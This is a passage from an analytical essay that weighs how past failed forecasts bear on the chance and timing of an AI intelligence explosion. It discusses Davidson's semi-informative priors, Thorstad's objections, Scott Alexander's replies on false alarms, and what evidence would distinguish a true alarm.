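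Davidson rejected that figure because the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The rule's results also depend on trivial choices, such as the length of a trial. With monthly trials instead of yearly ones, the ten-year chance would have been 99 percent. He therefore let the user choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version of his formula, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2.

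To choose N, he looked at several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He chose values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. With that value, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 percent. That chance rises to 8 percent if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, and to 15 percent if trials follow the growth in computing power. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

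In Davidson's framework, decades of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence against getting it soon. To put the probability much below 5 percent, someone must have believed before the research started that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the framework useless because research has no clear first trial whose probability anyone could sensibly state. Another, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, points out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts ten years ahead. Applying the prior to such projects is a fair way to test it. If each has a 4 percent chance of succeeding within sixteen years, about one in 25 should do so, and historians could check that rate against lists of old research goals.

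Davidson acknowledged a more serious limit. He deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI has come to AGI. Updating the calendar-year version to the end of 2026 adds six more failures and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, even though those six years produced ChatGPT and agents that do much of the programming at AI companies. The method can therefore supply a starting point, but it can't settle what to believe now. It also estimates only when AGI will arrive, and machines could match people without setting off an intelligence explosion.

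| Reference class | Record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a new world | No successes, allegedly | Close to zero |
| Forecasts of runaway technology | Eight failures, or three | 10 or 20 percent by Laplace's rule |
| Changes of growth mode | Three jumps of 60- to 250-fold | An explosion, perhaps around 2150 |
| New ways of producing design | Life and human intelligence | A break with everything before it |
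| Technologies a scientific field sets out to build | 11 examples, median 75 years | AGI is likely to take decades or longer |
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, the internet | Large effects spread over decades |

There is no neutral way to choose one row. People tend to choose the class that fits what they already believe, as Yudkowsky complained. But some of these classes can be combined. The last three concern different parts of the process, so AI could take decades to build, change research abruptly once it exists, and still spread slowly through the rest of the economy.

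### Who has to prove what?

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, bases his low probability for an intelligence explosion on the growth it would require rather than on failed forecasts. Something that grows by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even something that doubles every two years takes twenty. An explosion would require faster growth still, sustained until machines far surpass people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds that its defenders haven't supplied it.

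He uses von Foerster's equation as a warning against projecting a current growth rate indefinitely. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and anyone who extended that curve would have been badly wrong, because rapid growth often slows. He also argues that ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, for instance, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. His other reasons are that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and performance rises more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

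Thorstad also finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, can't show that each gain will keep producing an equal or larger one. This seems right, and nobody has since produced the long series of observations that the thesis needs.

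Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is less secure. He defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so whether an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary evidence depends on the disputed choice of reference class. Someone who starts from Hanson's growth modes would find another jump less extraordinary. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find also needs numbers, because progress can still speed up if the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The explosion he rejects is also very large, and he sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A tenfold speed-up of AI research that lasted three years and then faded would be consistent with everything he says.

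### A true alarm after many false ones

Scott Alexander replied twice in 2024 to arguments from past false alarms. In May, an essay released in audio as *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024) addressed the popular argument that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be too. Alexander objected that one mistaken fear shows only that some fears are mistaken. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, so anyone who wants a general rule has to show whether people more often worry too much or too little.

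Alexander admitted that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it shows nothing about AI in particular. Alexander's point defeats any argument from a single anecdote, but it is weaker against eight forecasts that resemble the AI forecast much more closely than the coffee example does.

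His second reply deals with repeated warnings. In an example from a December episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, a doctor warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 and 500 milligrams, and is wrong both times. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 and dies. Alexander concludes that a warning that something "will happen eventually" and might happen now is not a failed prediction just because the event hasn't happened yet.

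A numerical example shows what is right about this argument and what it assumes. Suppose the doctor is 90 percent sure that the drug is fatal at some dose up to 1,000 milligrams, and thinks the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

| Highest dose survived | Chance that the drug is fatal by 1,000 mg | Chance that the next 100 mg is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% |
| 500 mg | 82% | 16% |
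| 900 mg | 47% | 47% |

Each false alarm rightly makes the doctor less sure that the drug is deadly at all, but more worried about the next dose. The added worry depends on the fatal dose having an upper limit, because each safe dose then leaves a smaller range in which the fatal dose could lie. Without that limit, if the fatal dose could lie anywhere up to some enormous quantity, each safe dose makes the next one look safer, as in Davidson's formula. The doctor could then keep warning forever without being refuted, which is the usual complaint about Alexander's example.

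Whether past false alarms should lower the probability of an AI intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether AI research has a limited number of tasks left to automate. People who expect an explosion soon think it does, because AI already does part of the research. Doubters answer that nobody knows how many tasks remain, and that earlier researchers also thought they were close.

To recognize a true alarm, people need signs that past false alarms lacked. Fast growth in an input is not such a sign, because coal use, population and computing power all grew fast before false alarms. Neither is excitement among experts, which was common in the 1960s. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled is better evidence, but a single step up to a faster exponential can also happen without a runaway. If such a doubling had a 90 percent chance of appearing before an explosion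 and a 30 percent chance otherwise, seeing it would triple the odds of an explosion, raising a probability of 10 percent to 25 percent, or 20 percent to 43 percent. More reports based on the same company's data would not each triple the odds again.

Progress that sped up several times in a row while a company's chips and staff stayed the same would be much stronger evidence of an intelligence explosion. This is close to the test that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, and none of the earlier forecasters could point to anything like it. But if AI did nearly all of a company's research for several years with a fixed number of chips, and progress kept slowing, Good's claim about machines that design better machines would finally have been tested and found wrong.

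### Possibility, timing and trust

Much of the disagreement comes from using the record of past predictions to answer three different questions. One is whether an explosion is possible, and the record provides little evidence on that. Most of the failed predictions involved machines that could not have produced an explosion, so the answer depends on returns to research and on bottlenecks, which are the subject of Thorstad's objections and the replies to them. The main exception is the population loop, which mostly shows that a loop can stop for reasons its forecasters left out.

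Past false alarms are better evidence about when an intelligence explosion might happen than about whether it will. Suppose a reader gives an explosion a 30 percent chance this century, including 10 percent before 2030. Early forecasters were often decades too early, which is a reason to move some of that 10 percent to later years but little reason to lower the 30 percent. Even this shift is uncertain, because AI has recently passed particular tests earlier than experts expected.

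Past false alarms matter most in deciding how far to trust the people who announce an explosion, though even here the right evidence is each forecaster's own record. Good's misses are little reason to doubt Kokotajlo, who has published dated forecasts and revised them in public, and whose group's model underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Companies with shares to sell deserve more suspicion, regardless of von Foerster's errors. Anyone who distrusts all of them can still look at the measurements, if the companies let outsiders see them.
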